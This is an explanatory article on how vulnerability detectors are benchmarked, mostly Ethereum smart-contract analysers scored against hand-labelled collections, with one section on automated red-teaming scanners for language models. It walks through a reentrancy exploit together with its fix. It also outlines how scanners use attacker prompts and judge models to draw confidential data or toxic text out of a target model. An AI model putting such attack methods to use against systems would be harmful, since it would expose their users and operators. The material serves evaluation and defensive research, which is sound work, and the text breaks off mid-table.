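# Comparing vulnerability detectors on labelled benchmarks: what smart-contract analysis shows for AI red-teaming tools

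## How detectors for contracts and AI models are compared

A vulnerability detector is a program that examines a target and reports flaws in it. Researchers compare detectors by running them on a benchmark, a shared collection of targets, and checking the reports against labels. A label records a judgment that a target has or lacks a particular flaw, and the labels researchers treat as correct are called the ground truth. Security researchers have compared smart-contract detectors this way since about 2018. More recently, they have begun to compare automated red-teaming tools, which send test prompts to an AI model and report the ones that produced a failure.

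### Smart contracts and reentrancy

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and runs. Most research on contract flaws concerns the Ethereum blockchain, where contracts can hold money. According to the Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts*, nobody can delete a contract by default, and nobody can reverse a transaction with it. Developers have good reason to look for flaws before deployment, because correcting one afterwards usually means publishing a new contract and moving the users to it.

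Detectors most often target reentrancy, a flaw that lets an outside contract call back in before the first call has finished updating its records. The function below, written in Ethereum's main programming language, Solidity, has this flaw because it pays out a depositor's money before updating the balance.

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint owed = balances[msg.sender];              // look up the caller's balance
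    (bool paid, ) = msg.sender.call{value: owed}("");  // send the money
    require(paid);                                 // stop if the payment failed
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;                      // record that the caller has been paid
}
```

Suppose the caller has deposited 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and other people have deposited 9. The function looks up the caller's 1 ether and sends it. If the caller is itself a contract, receiving the money triggers code in that contract, which can call `withdraw` again. The last line has not run yet, so the recorded balance is still 1 ether and the function pays a second time. This can repeat until all 10 ether are gone. Moving the last line above the payment fixes this, because a second call then finds a balance of zero. The best-known reentrancy attack was on an investment fund called the DAO in 2016. *Turn the Rudder* (Zheng, Zhong and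 colleagues, 2023) puts the loss from that attack at about $150 million, and the loss from a 2022 attack on the Fei Protocol at $80 million.

Some functions with their lines in this order are not open to theft. *Security Considerations*, a page of Solidity's official documentation, has a version that pays with an older command, `send`. That command gives the recipient too little computation to change stored data, and the documentation describes the problem there as "not too serious". The function has a weakness (a risky pattern) but hardly a vulnerability (a weakness that someone can exploit). A detector that flags it is correct if the labels record weaknesses, but raises a false alarm if they record vulnerabilities.

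### Kinds of analyser

Detectors for contracts, also called analysers, are static if they examine the code without running it and dynamic if they run it. A pattern matcher searches the code for arrangements that experts associate with a flaw, such as a payment placed before the balance update. Symbolic execution replaces the inputs with symbols and works out which paths through the program some input could reach, so it covers many inputs at once. A fuzzer runs the contract on many generated, concrete inputs and checks for abnormal results, such as a caller receiving more than they deposited. Machine-learning detectors learn from example contracts which features tend to accompany a flaw. A language-model detector gives the source code to a general-purpose model and prompts it to identify any flaws.

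Many tools mix these methods, and some use methods not listed above. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection*, class the well-known analysers Oyente and Mythril as symbolic execution tools. They put Slither, another common tool, in a separate class of tools that translate a contract into a simpler intermediate form and then analyse that form.

Language-model detectors answer in prose, which has to be converted into labels before it can be scored, a step that most older tools don't need. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) repeats an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used a second prompt to convert each answer into a 0 or a 1 for each of nine types of flaw. Chen and colleagues checked 50 conversions by hand and found that 47 agreed with the original answer, two left something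 out and one added something made up. The error is small here, but it comes from the scoring procedure and would still raise or lower the detector's score.

### Scoring a detector

Take an invented test of 200 contracts, of which 40 have a reentrancy flaw. A detector flags 50 of the 200.

| | Has the flaw | Lacks the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 50 |
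| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 140 (true negatives) | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, is 30 / (30 + 20) = 0.60.
- Recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75.
- The false-positive rate, the share of flawless contracts that it flags, is 20 / (20 + 140) = 0.125.
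- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

Accuracy is less useful because most of the contracts are sound. The detector classifies 170 of 200 contracts correctly, or 85%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 80%. Recall on its own is easy to inflate, since a program that flagged all 200 would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of targets that have the flaw, and falls as flaws become rarer even if the detector itself doesn't change.

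F1 combines false alarms and missed flaws into one number, so a detector that raises many false alarms can score about the same as one that misses many flaws. This happened when Iuliano and colleagues ran five language models on SmartBugs curated, which has 142 contracts labelled for nine types of flaw. The scores below are macro averages, meaning that the researchers computed each measure for every type of flaw and then took the mean, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

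| Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3.5 35B | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| RWKV-7 13.3B | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

These models are old or small, so their scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do, but they illustrate the measures well. Gemma and RWKV differ by only 0.06 in F1, yet Gemma finds most of the flaws and raises a false alarm on more than half of the negative cases, while RWKV misses 70% of the flaws and raises far fewer alarms. An auditor who must not miss a flaw would choose Gemma, but a developer who switches off noisy tools would not. Averages across flaw types also obscure large differences, such as GPT-4's false-positive rates of 0.67 for access-control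 flaws and 0.07 for bad random-number generation.

All 142 contracts have at least one flaw, so the contracts counted as free of reentrancy flaws are ones labelled with a different flaw. If the labellers missed a reentrancy flaw in one of these contracts, a detector that finds it loses points.

Another measure, discrimination, deals with tools that flag every suspicious construct, safe or not. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015), by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, mostly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes test programs that come in pairs, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. A tool that flags both programs in every pair has perfect recall and 50% precision, which looks respectable. Discrimination therefore credits a detection only if the tool did not report the same flaw in the repaired version.

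### What the labels allow

Calculating the four measures requires every cell of the table, and therefore a fully labelled test set, in which someone has recorded whether each flaw under study is present in each target. Such sets are hard to get. Delaitre and colleagues want a test set to have three properties: enough flaws of each type for meaningful statistics, known ground truth, and code that resembles what people use. They know of no collection with all three. Large production programs lack ground truth. Programs with publicly reported vulnerabilities are realistic but have few reported flaws. Researchers can generate small programs with any number of planted flaws and label them completely, but these programs are less realistic.

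Partly labelled sets are a common compromise, but they distort scores in ways that depend on which labels are missing. Suppose the only labels in the invented test come from an audit that listed 24 of the 40 flawed contracts, and the detector flagged 18 of those 24. Its recall on the list is 0.75, the same as its true recall. But the detector also correctly flagged 12 contracts missing from the list. If a scorer counts every unlisted report as an error, the detector's measured precision is 18/50, or 0.36, although its true precision is 0.60.

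Pooled labels have the reverse problem, because reviewers examine only the items that at least one tool flagged. If they check this detector's 50 reports, they find the 30 correct ones and can compute its precision properly. That leaves 150 unexamined contracts, 10 of which are flawed. If a second detector catches 4 of those 10, the pool contains 34 known flaws. The first detector's recall then appears to be 30/34, or 0.88, instead of the true 30/40, or 0.75, because the calculation omits the six flaws that both tools missed.

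With an unlabelled set, researchers can count reports and measure overlap, the share of findings reported by more than one tool, but they cannot tell a sensitive tool from one that raises many false alarms. Agreement among tools is some evidence that a report is correct, but it is weaker evidence when the tools use the same technique and could make the same mistake.

### The size of the contract field

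These difficulties matter because there is so much work on contracts. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks*, Iuliano and Di Nucci (2024) reviewed the literature on Ethereum, updating an earlier review of work up to 2021. Their search, which in the current version runs to March 2025, returned 3,380 papers, of which 222 met their standards. From these they collected 219 tools, 133 benchmarks and 192 types of vulnerability. Of the tools, 145 use only static analysis, 39 use only dynamic analysis and 35 use both. Among the tools and benchmarks collected, 101 tools and 77 benchmarks are publicly available.

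Tools are spread very unevenly across vulnerability types. The reviewers found 130 tools for reentrancy and 78 for dependence on a block's timestamp, the next most popular target, but none for 113 of the 192 types. Two analysers with similar overall scores may therefore cover quite different flaws, and tools that look for popular flaws will score better on a benchmark that contains mostly those flaws.

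The reviewers reached the figure of 192 by starting with 561 entries, removing duplicates to get 420, and then grouping entries that described the same problem under different names. Anyone who compares tools has to do similar sorting, because each tool names flaws differently and a person must decide which report matches which label. If a tool claims only to detect "access control" problems, a category that covers many distinct flaws, it may be unclear which label its reports match.

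Benchmarks also go out of date. SmartBugs-wild, the one researchers use most, consists mainly of contracts written in Solidity 0.4, while real applications now mostly use version 0.8. The change affects 62 tools that look for integer overflow, in which a number passes its maximum and wraps round to zero. Version 0.8 stops such a calculation by default, and Iuliano and Di Nucci conclude that all 62 tools produce false alarms on newer contracts. Some of the tools' warnings can still be correct, because Solidity's documentation explains that programmers can turn the check off. But a tool's precision on old contracts does not reliably predict its precision on new ones. The reviewers still could not tell which approach works best for a given vulnerability.

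### Scanners for AI models

Automated red-teaming tools, or scanners, are built differently. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four scanners and found the same two parts in each. An attacker supplies prompts meant to draw out a response that the model should not give, such as confidential data or toxic text. A judge, which Brokman and colleagues call an evaluator, then decides from the response whether the attack succeeded.

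Either part can be a fixed procedure or a language model. Garak, a scanner associated with Nvidia, mostly sends prompts from a stored collection and searches the responses for particular strings. Microsoft's PyRIT uses one language model to write the prompts and another to judge the results. It can also hold a conversation over several turns, with the judge deciding after each response whether to continue. Giskard gives its models a description of the system under test and usually a list of requirements for a valid response. Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tests code that the target model writes, and its judge applies rules from security experts to detect insecure code.

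The usual score for AI scanners is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. Contract analysis has no close counterpart to this measure. Contract analysers all receive the same contract and answer the same question, while each scanner comes with its own test prompts. In Brokman and colleagues' comparison, Garak used 3,947 prompts and Giskard used 190 against the same four language models. If one scanner reports a higher rate than another on the same model, its prompts may be more effective or its judge more lenient, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

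Researchers can score the judge with the same kind of table as a contract analyser by comparing its verdicts with those of people who read the same responses. Judges do make mistakes, and no ground truth existed, so Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand responses for this comparison. But a judge's recall covers only the responses that the prompts produced. Measuring the whole scanner's recall would require a list of every failure the model is capable of, and usually no agreed list exists. Failures that no prompt triggered are missing from the table, like contract flaws that every tool in a pool failed to detect.

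When a study ranks one detector above another, the difference can come from the detectors, but also from the labels, the definitions of a flaw, the choice of targets or the judge. Contract researchers have rechecked enough of their own comparisons to explain in fair detail how much each contributes. The questions for AI model scanners are which of the same errors recur, and whether the remedies that worked for contracts can be used when nobody has a full list of what the tools should find.

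## Nine tools on 47,587 Ethereum contracts, and the later hand check

Many later comparisons of contract analysers take their contracts, tools or list of flaws from *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux and Abreu, 2019). The study ran nine analysers on a small labelled set of Ethereum contracts and a large unlabelled one. Until then, researchers who wanted to compare a new tool with older ones had to ask other teams for their test contracts. The study came with SmartBugs, a framework that runs each tool in its own software container and converts the output to a common format, so that others could repeat the comparison or add tools.

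The researchers could measure recall on the small set. The large set had no labels, so they used agreement among the tools as a substitute. Seven years later, Salzano, Antenucci and colleagues read and labelled about 1,500 of the same contracts by hand for *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2026). Their labels can be used to check how well agreement worked as a substitute.

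### The tools and the two sets

Durieux and Abreu started with 35 candidate tools. They kept the nine that were publicly available, ran from a command line, needed only Solidity source code and reported flaws. Three of the nine (Osiris, Maian and HoneyBadger) build on a fourth, Oyente, so the study has fewer independent methods than tools.

The labelled set has 69 contracts, about 80% of them from GitHub repositories. Some are real contracts with known flaws, and others were written to illustrate a flaw. The labels cover 115 flaws and give the line and category of each. The categories come from the DASP Top 10, a list by the Decentralized Application Security Project. They include reentrancy, arithmetic flaws such as integer overflow, bad randomness, and "unchecked low-level calls", where a contract continues without checking whether a payment or call has failed. The set later grew to 142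 contracts and became SmartBugs curated. Iuliano and colleagues ran their five language models on this larger set.

For the large set, the researchers collected the addresses of 2,263,096 contracts with at least one transaction. The website Etherscan had source code for 972,975 of them, but 95% of those files were copies that differed at most in spacing. Removing the copies left 47,518 contracts, and the 69 labelled ones bring the total to the 47,587 in the paper's title.

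The runs took 564 days of computing time, with a limit of 30 minutes for each tool on each contract. Manticore and Maian needed too many resources to run on all 47,587 contracts. Dividing each tool's total running time by its average time per contract gives about 10,800 contracts for Manticore and 13,500 for Maian, so their low counts in the last column below mean little.

| Tool | Method | Labelled flaws found (of 115) | Contracts flagged (of 47,518) |
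|---|---|---|---|
| Mythril | Symbolic execution with other analyses | 31 | 22,994 |
| Slither | Static analysis of a simplified form of the code | 20 | 22,269 |
| Oyente | Symbolic execution | 17 | 34,764 |
| Osiris | Extension of Oyente for integer flaws | 16 | 14,665 |
| Manticore | Symbolic execution | 13 | 1,203 |
| SmartCheck | Pattern matching on source code | 13 | 24,906 |
| Securify | Static analysis of compiled code | 10 | 8,781 |
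| HoneyBadger | Oyente-based search for decoy contracts | 2 | 46 |
| Maian | Oyente-based search for contracts that leak or trap money, or that outsiders can destroy | 0 | 179 |

### Detection on the labelled set

Together the nine tools found 48 of the 115 labelled flaws, or 42%. The abstract describes these flaws as "detected by all the tools", which here means that at least one tool found each one.

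The misses are concentrated in a few categories. No tool found any of the 31 bad-randomness flaws or the single short-address flaw, and Durieux and Abreu point out that the developers had not designed the tools to detect either kind. Without those two categories, the tools found 48 of 83 flaws, or 58%. They found 19 of 22 arithmetic flaws and 7 of 8 reentrancy flaws, but only 5 of 19 access-control flaws and none of the 7 denial-of-service flaws. The overall 42% therefore depends heavily on how many examples of each category the researchers happened to collect.

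Mythril had the highest recall (which the paper calls accuracy), at 27%. It also issued the most warnings, 215 of the nine tools' 769 on these contracts. Most of the 769 match no label, but some of those may be correct, because the set is only partly labelled. For the same reason, the study could not measure precision.

Mythril and Slither together found 42 flaws, nearly as many as all nine tools combined. The next-best pairs found 33, according to the figures SmartBugs publishes for every pair. One of those pairs is Mythril and HoneyBadger, although HoneyBadger is not meant to find vulnerabilities. It happened to match two labels in a leftover category where Mythril found nothing.

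Recall on so few flaws is weak evidence of how a tool performs elsewhere. Mythril, Osiris, Oyente, Securify and SmartCheck each found 5 of the 8 labelled reentrancy flaws. In the large set of deployed contracts, however, Oyente reported reentrancy in 308, Osiris in 496, SmartCheck in 847, Securify in 2,033 and Mythril in 8,454, about 27 times as many as Oyente.

### Whether the tools flagged 93% or 97%

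The study's best-known result is that at least one tool reported a flaw in most contracts in the large set, but the paper gives the share as both 93% and 97%. The 93% comes from the results table, where 44,589 of the 47,518 contracts have at least one report in a DASP category. The 97%, which would be about 46,100 contracts, appears without a count in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. Later authors, including Salzano and colleagues, quote the 97%.

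The higher figure may include messages that fit none of the categories. On the labelled set, the tools produced 141 types of message, and the researchers could assign only 97 to the DASP list. The other 44 include warnings about bad practice, such as the use of inline assembly (low-level instructions inside Solidity code). A contract that received only such warnings would be missing from the table. The researchers do not say whether this explains the difference. The SmartBugs results page gives the same count, 44,589, as 93.97%, which implies a total of about 47,450 contracts. The lower figure is better to cite because it is reported with a count.

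Both figures combine the reports of all nine tools, so adding a tool can only raise them, and one noisy tool can account for most of the total. Neither figure therefore estimates how many contracts really have a flaw. Oyente alone flagged 73% of the contracts, almost always for an arithmetic flaw. Durieux and Abreu took the high share as a sign of many false alarms.

### Agreement in place of labels

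For the large set, the researchers assumed that a flaw is more likely to be real if more tools report it, so they counted how many tools reported each one. The large majority of flaws were reported by just one tool each. Four or more tools agreed on reentrancy in 133 contracts, under 1% of the 14,747 with at least one reentrancy report. Four or more agreed on an arithmetic flaw in 937 contracts.

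Arithmetic flaws were the exception, with 71% reported by more than one tool. Some of that agreement probably comes from shared code, because Osiris is an extension of Oyente and both reported many arithmetic flaws.

Agreement with HoneyBadger is evidence against another tool's report, because HoneyBadger looks for honeypots, which are contracts deliberately written to look vulnerable. It appears that anyone can drain the contract's money after first sending in some of their own, but the exploit fails and the contract keeps the payment. A reentrancy report from HoneyBadger therefore means that the contract imitates the flaw, and any other tool that reports reentrancy there has probably raised a false alarm.

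HoneyBadger reported 19 contracts that imitate reentrancy, and three other tools reported reentrancy in 15 of them. If HoneyBadger counts as one of the four tools in the total of 133, up to 15 of the cases with the strongest agreement are decoys. Three tools can easily make the same mistake on a decoy because its author copied the pattern they all search for.

Two members of the same team later joined a larger study, *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (di Angelo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), which ran 12 tools on 248,328 pieces of bytecode, the compiled form of a contract. These represent all 48 million contracts deployed on Ethereum's main blockchain by January 2022. The researchers again measured overlap but declined to give true and false positive rates, because they knew of no ground truth that was large, consistent and balanced enough. The number of reported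 weaknesses fell over the years, but the tools also worked less well on newer contracts, so the fall is not clear evidence that contracts became safer.

### How often two agreeing tools were right

The way Salzano and colleagues chose their contracts allows a partial test of agreement between tools, although that was not their aim. They wanted a sample that covered several categories of flaw, so they selected it using the stored results of the nine tools. They treated a contract as probably having a flaw in a category if at least two tools, not counting HoneyBadger, had reported that category. They then drew 2,737 contracts in proportion to the categories. A contract on which no two tools agreed would belong to no category, so every contract in the sample should have at least one category that two tools reported, although the paper does not state this.

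Two researchers and a blockchain practitioner read the contracts in random order, without consulting any tool, and stopped at about 1,500. A second person checked each verdict. They judged 418 of 1,501 contracts, or 28%, to be free of flaws, so by these labels every flaw that two tools had agreed on in those 418 was a false alarm. The real error rate when two tools agree is probably higher than 28%, because the flaw in each of the remaining 1,083 contracts may differ from the one the tools agreed on. The paper does not compare the two category by category.

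The figures for reentrancy suggest a much higher error rate. Two tools agreed on reentrancy in 570 of the 2,737 sampled contracts. Since the readers took the contracts in random order, about 313 of the 570 should be among the 1,501 that they read. The finished collection has 2,182 contracts, because it also includes SmartBugs curated and 538 contracts from ZEUS, an older collection whose labels the readers rechecked. Only 91 lines in the whole collection have a reentrancy label.

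Some of those 91 lines come from SmartBugs curated. *SCRUBD* (Yashavant, Chavda and colleagues, 2024) counts 31 functions there with a reentrancy label, and Salzano and colleagues confirmed all of that set's labels. This leaves at most 60 lines from other sources. Even if each of the 60 were in a different contract where two tools had agreed, the tools would have been right in about 60 of 313 cases, or one in five.

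This estimate is uncertain because the readers may have defined reentrancy more narrowly than the tools do. If so, some of the agreed reports describe a real weakness that the readers did not count. The same calculation is uninformative for arithmetic flaws because it compares about 1,380 contracts with agreed reports to 1,405 labelled lines, and one contract can have many such lines. Two tools had agreed on an arithmetic flaw in 92% of the sampled contracts, so the 28% mostly describes arithmetic reports.

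The sample also has no comparison group, because it excludes contracts on which the tools did not agree, so it can't show whether agreement makes a flaw more likely. At least one flaw turned up in 72% of the contracts with agreed reports, but the share among contracts that only one tool flagged could be just as high or much lower.

The results still show that agreement between two tools should not be used as a label. Yashavant and colleagues make a similar objection to a collection labelled by majority vote among three tools, two of which were known for false alarms.

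### Nineteen tools against 3,381 labelled lines

Salzano and colleagues ran 19 tools, all those in SmartBugs 2.0 except HoneyBadger, on the finished collection, which has 3,381 labelled flaws, each tied to a line. The researchers scored every tool with and without the 1,405 arithmetic labels, because newer versions of Solidity stop integer overflow by default.

| Tool | Precision, all flaws | Recall, all flaws | Precision, no arithmetic | Recall, no arithmetic |
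|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Conkas | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Osiris | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Solhint | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| SmartCheck | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| sFuzz | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Mythril | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

By these labels, about five in six Slither reports and 14 in 15 Solhint reports are false alarms. Conkas has the highest recall when arithmetic flaws are included, because it found 904 of them and Slither found only 80. When they are excluded, Slither has the highest recall. The paper favours these two tools for the number of flaws they find. The fuzzer sFuzz has the highest F1 with or without arithmetic flaws, but it takes nearly ten minutes per contract, while Slither takes about one second.

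The paper gives recall as 0.44 for Slither and 0.48 for Conkas, but Slither found 1,290 of the 3,381 labels and Conkas 1,294, which is 38% each. The paper does not explain the difference.

Mythril, the best tool on the 69 contracts in 2019, came close to the bottom here, and several of its runs ended because the contract failed to compile. Five tools produced no findings that counted. Manticore crashed or ran out of time on every contract, while Pakala, Ethainter, eThor and teEther finished their runs but reported nothing in the DASP categories. The shorter time limit may have hurt Manticore, which had 15 minutes per contract in 2026. In 2019 it averaged 24 minutes per contract on the large set, under a 30-minute limit. Maian, MadMax and Semgrep had a recall below 0.01. Many of Semgrep's reports concern inefficient code, which the DASP list does not cover, so its score is a poor measure of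 how well it does what it was designed to do.

To find a good combination of tools, the researchers also grouped them by how similar their reports were and took from each of three groups the tool that had found the most labelled flaws. Together, these three tools (Conkas, Slither and SmartCheck) found 1,518 of the 1,976 non-arithmetic flaws, or 76.78%, and 2,481 of all 3,381 flaws, or 73.38%. Running all three takes less than a minute per contract on average.

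These percentages are recall, which cannot fall when a tool joins the combination. The paper gives no precision for the trio, but Slither's figures set a rough upper limit. If its 1,210 correct non-arithmetic reports are 16% of its total, it also raised about 6,300 false alarms, or roughly three per contract. The trio's reports include all of these, so even if Conkas and SmartCheck added no false alarms, at most about 19% of the trio's reports would be correct.

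The trio's advantage over earlier combinations is also uncertain. The researchers chose the three tools using the same labels they then tested them on, which favours the trio. They compare its result with the 37% that Mythril and Slither reached in 2019, but that figure comes from the 69-contract set. The significance tests do not solve this problem, because their odds ratios of 4.70 and 5.64 both imply a rate of 37% for the older pair. The researchers therefore appear to have reused the 2019 figure in these tests instead of results from the new contracts.

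### Matching by line, function or contract

All of these scores depend on how close a report must be to a label to count as a match. In the `withdraw` function shown earlier, a labeller might mark the line that sends the money, while a tool reports the line that updates the balance. A scorer who matches reports by function would count one correct detection, but one who matches by line would count a false alarm and a missed flaw, even though the tool found the right problem.

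Matching by contract is too generous. According to Yashavant and colleagues, the 31 contracts labelled with reentrancy in SmartBugs curated contain 177 functions, 31 of which have the flaw. A tool that flagged one harmless function in each contract would have perfect recall by contract but zero recall by function.

Salzano and colleagues chose line labels partly because developers and researchers prefer them. In their survey, 68% of respondents gave line labels the top score for usefulness, compared with 21% for function labels and 10% for contract labels. But the team could require a matching line only from tools that report lines, and accepted the right category from the others. The test therefore seems to have been easier for Vandal, which reads bytecode and had a precision of 0.28, than for Slither, so the difference between their scores is hard to interpret.

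Before matching anything, a scorer has to translate each tool's messages into categories. Salzano and colleagues reused the translations from the 2019 study and added 155. Two people independently assigned each new message to a category and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). This figure covers only the message translations, not the contract labels.

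The translation can raise or lower a tool's score. A message without a category is dropped, so it counts as neither a correct detection nor a false alarm. A broad category can hide distinctions that the tool made. Slither, for example, divides its reentrancy reports into subtypes, including "benign" (Sendner, Petzi and colleagues, 2023, *Vulnerability Scanners for Ethereum Smart Contracts*). If a scorer translates every subtype as reentrancy, a warning that Slither labels harmless can count as a false alarm.

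### GPT-4o on simple and real contracts

The 2026 study also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI and its competitors have long since surpassed. Its scores are out of date, but they still show how much the unit of matching and the choice of contracts can affect results.

Chen and colleagues had earlier scored the model by function on SmartBugs curated. Salzano and colleagues repeated the test by line, with their own prompt. Average recall fell from 83.6% to 47.7%, precision rose from 20.2% to 26.5%, and F1 rose only slightly, from 29.9% to 31.8%. GPT-4o often miscounted lines, so the researchers asked it to quote the faulty line and used a script to find the line number.

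The 31.8% is a macro average over nine categories, and the short-address category has only one labelled flaw. GPT-4o found it and scored an F1 of 66.7% in that category. The average of the other eight categories is about 27%, so a single flaw raised the overall average by more than four points.

On 400 real contracts, drawn at random from those the readers had labelled, F1 fell to 1.9%, with a precision of 5.6% and a recall of 3.3%. These contracts are about three times as long on average as those in SmartBugs curated, and their code branches far more. GPT-4o might also have seen SmartBugs curated during training. To check this, the researchers collected 50 simple examples and 50 real contracts that appeared after the model's training data ended. F1 was 71% on the simple examples and 8% on the real contracts. The model could not have memorised the new examples themselves, so the simplicity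 of benchmark contracts probably explains much of the difference.

### A second measure of disagreement

Sendner and colleagues measured agreement on a different, larger set. They ran 13 tools on the source code of 77,219 contracts and four tools on more than 4 million pieces of bytecode. They count 17 tools in total, but Maian, Oyente and Mythril are in both groups, so there are 14 distinct tools.

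Nine of the tools looked for reentrancy in source code, but they never all flagged the same contract. Seven looked for contracts that an outsider could destroy, and three or more of them agreed on only 70 contracts. The tools agreed a little more on arithmetic flaws, where all those compared flagged the same 30 cases. Sendner and colleagues looked for flaws that several tools confirmed, and concluded that combining tools would not be very useful in practice. Salzano and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their three tools because they counted flaws that at least one tool had found.

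Requiring all nine tools to agree is a severe standard, and part of the apparent disagreement comes from runs that failed. If a tool did not finish on a contract, the researchers counted the contract as not flagged, since a developer would see no warning in either case. Only five of the 13 source-code tools finished on at least half of the contracts, and three of those five (Slither, Mythril and Artemis) look for reentrancy. Even if the other six reentrancy tools had each finished on half of the contracts, independently of one another, all six would have examined only about 1,200 of the 77,219.

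The tools also show signs of real inconsistency. Mythril accepts both source code and bytecode, but none of the contracts it flagged for reentrancy from source code were among those it flagged from bytecode. The reasons Sendner and colleagues give for disagreement include the tools' different ages, changes in the Solidity compiler and in how people write contracts, and differing definitions of a flaw.

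They could measure the effect of definitions directly, because they had also labelled 13,773 contracts for reentrancy by hand, starting from the large SmartBugs set. In the narrow version of these labels, only payments made with the command `call` can be reentrant. The broad version also includes `send` and the similarly limited `transfer`. The researchers scored each tool only on contracts where it had finished. Slither's results under both versions were:

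| | `call` only | `call`, `send` and `transfer` |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 411 | 1,190 |
| False alarms | 1,483 | 704 |
| Missed flaws | 41 | 186 |
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Recall | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Slither made the same 1,894 reports in both columns, and only the labels changed. Other tools scored lower under the broad definition. The fuzzer ConFuzzius fell from an F1 of 0.25 to 0.10 because it reported few of the additional cases. Securify2, a successor to Securify, had a slight lead under the `call` definition with 0.38, although it finished analysing only 662 contracts, 18 of them with the flaw. Slither led under the broad definition. Some of the disagreement over the 77,219 contracts may therefore come from tools correctly applying different definitions.

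## Errors and contradictions in thirteen hand-labelled collections

People who label contracts by hand also make mistakes and work from different definitions, but most collections of labels have never been compared with one another. In *Consolidation of Ground Truth Sets for Weakness Detection in Smart Contracts*, Di Angelo and Salzer (2023) merged thirteen public collections of labelled Ethereum contracts and looked for conflicts. They excluded collections labelled by tools and accepted only those in which people had checked the contracts by hand or injected the flaws on purpose.

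The thirteen hold 25,226 judgments, each of which records whether one contract has one particular flaw.

| Collection | Judgments | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSmells | 11,740 | Two researchers read the source code and discussed disagreements |
| ZEUS | 10,533 | Developers checked each result of their own tool |
| eThor | 720 | Developers rechecked the reentrancy labels in ZEUS |
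| ContractFuzzer | 379 | Developers checked contracts that their own tool had flagged |
| SolidiFI | 350 | Researchers injected seven types of bug into 50 contracts |
| EverEvolvingGame | 344 | Researchers inspected transactions instead of code |
| Doublade | 319 | Developers looked for false alarms in their own tool's results |
| NPChecker | 250 | Developers read 50 randomly chosen contracts |
| Five others, including SmartBugs curated | 591 | Mostly teaching examples and contracts from older collections |

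CodeSmells and ZEUS supply 88% of the judgments. Several of the other collections began with the output of the developers' own tool, so, like pooled labels, they leave out vulnerabilities that were never flagged. For example, all 379 ContractFuzzer judgments are positive because the developers checked only contracts that ContractFuzzer had flagged. The tool would have perfect recall on that collection even if it missed many vulnerabilities in other contracts.

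### How the collections were merged

Some collections identify a contract by its blockchain address and others by a source file. Di Angelo and Salzer looked up the missing information on the blockchain and on Etherscan. They then removed comments and spacing from the source code and blanked out the metadata that the compiler adds to compiled code, since none of these affect what a contract does. Finally, they computed fingerprints of the code, which are short strings that are identical for identical files.

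Two judgments counted as being about the same contract if one of these matched:

- the address and the blockchain;
- the source-code fingerprint and the contract's name, because one file can contain several contracts;
- the fingerprint of the deployment code, which is the compiled code that creates the contract, unless the flaw is visible only in the Solidity source;
- the fingerprint of the runtime code, which is the part that stays on the blockchain, but only for flaws that must be visible there. The constructor runs once at deployment and is not part of the runtime code, so two contracts with the same runtime code can have different flaws in their constructors.

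They then cleaned each collection separately and set aside 4,728 judgments. Of these, 397 had no verdict and 153, all from ZEUS, did not clearly identify a contract. Another 4,018 were duplicates, 3,009 of them in ZEUS. People often deploy the same token or wallet code at many addresses, so a benchmark that keeps every copy counts a tool's same correct or incorrect verdict many times.

The remaining 160 contradicted another judgment in the same collection. CodeSmells had 103 of these contradictions and ZEUS had 48, including 18 where the same identifier appeared more than once with different verdicts. Differences between teams' definitions can't explain these cases, since each collection came from one team.

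This left 20,498 judgments. To compare them, di Angelo and Salzer mapped each collection's categories to the SWC registry (Smart Contract Weakness Classification), a list of 37 types of weakness, and added a few types that the registry lacks. They had to split the "access control" label in SmartBugs curated among six SWC types. Another 5,375 judgments, nearly all from CodeSmells, had no counterpart because they concern matters such as needlessly expensive data types.

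Of the 20,498 judgments, only 2,089 overlap with a judgment from another collection on the same contract and type of flaw, so about 90% of the labels can't be checked against another collection. (The paper also prints 2,098, but its count of 18,409 judgments without an overlap leaves 2,089.) Most of the overlap comes from ZEUS and eThor, which share 691 contracts because the eThor team started from the ZEUS collection.

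### Errors and differences of definition

Among the overlapping judgments, 458 (22%) disagree with a judgment from another collection. Di Angelo and Salzer reviewed these by hand and counted a judgment as an error only if it was wrong under its own collection's definition.

| Type of flaw | Judgments in conflict | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 349 | 13 |
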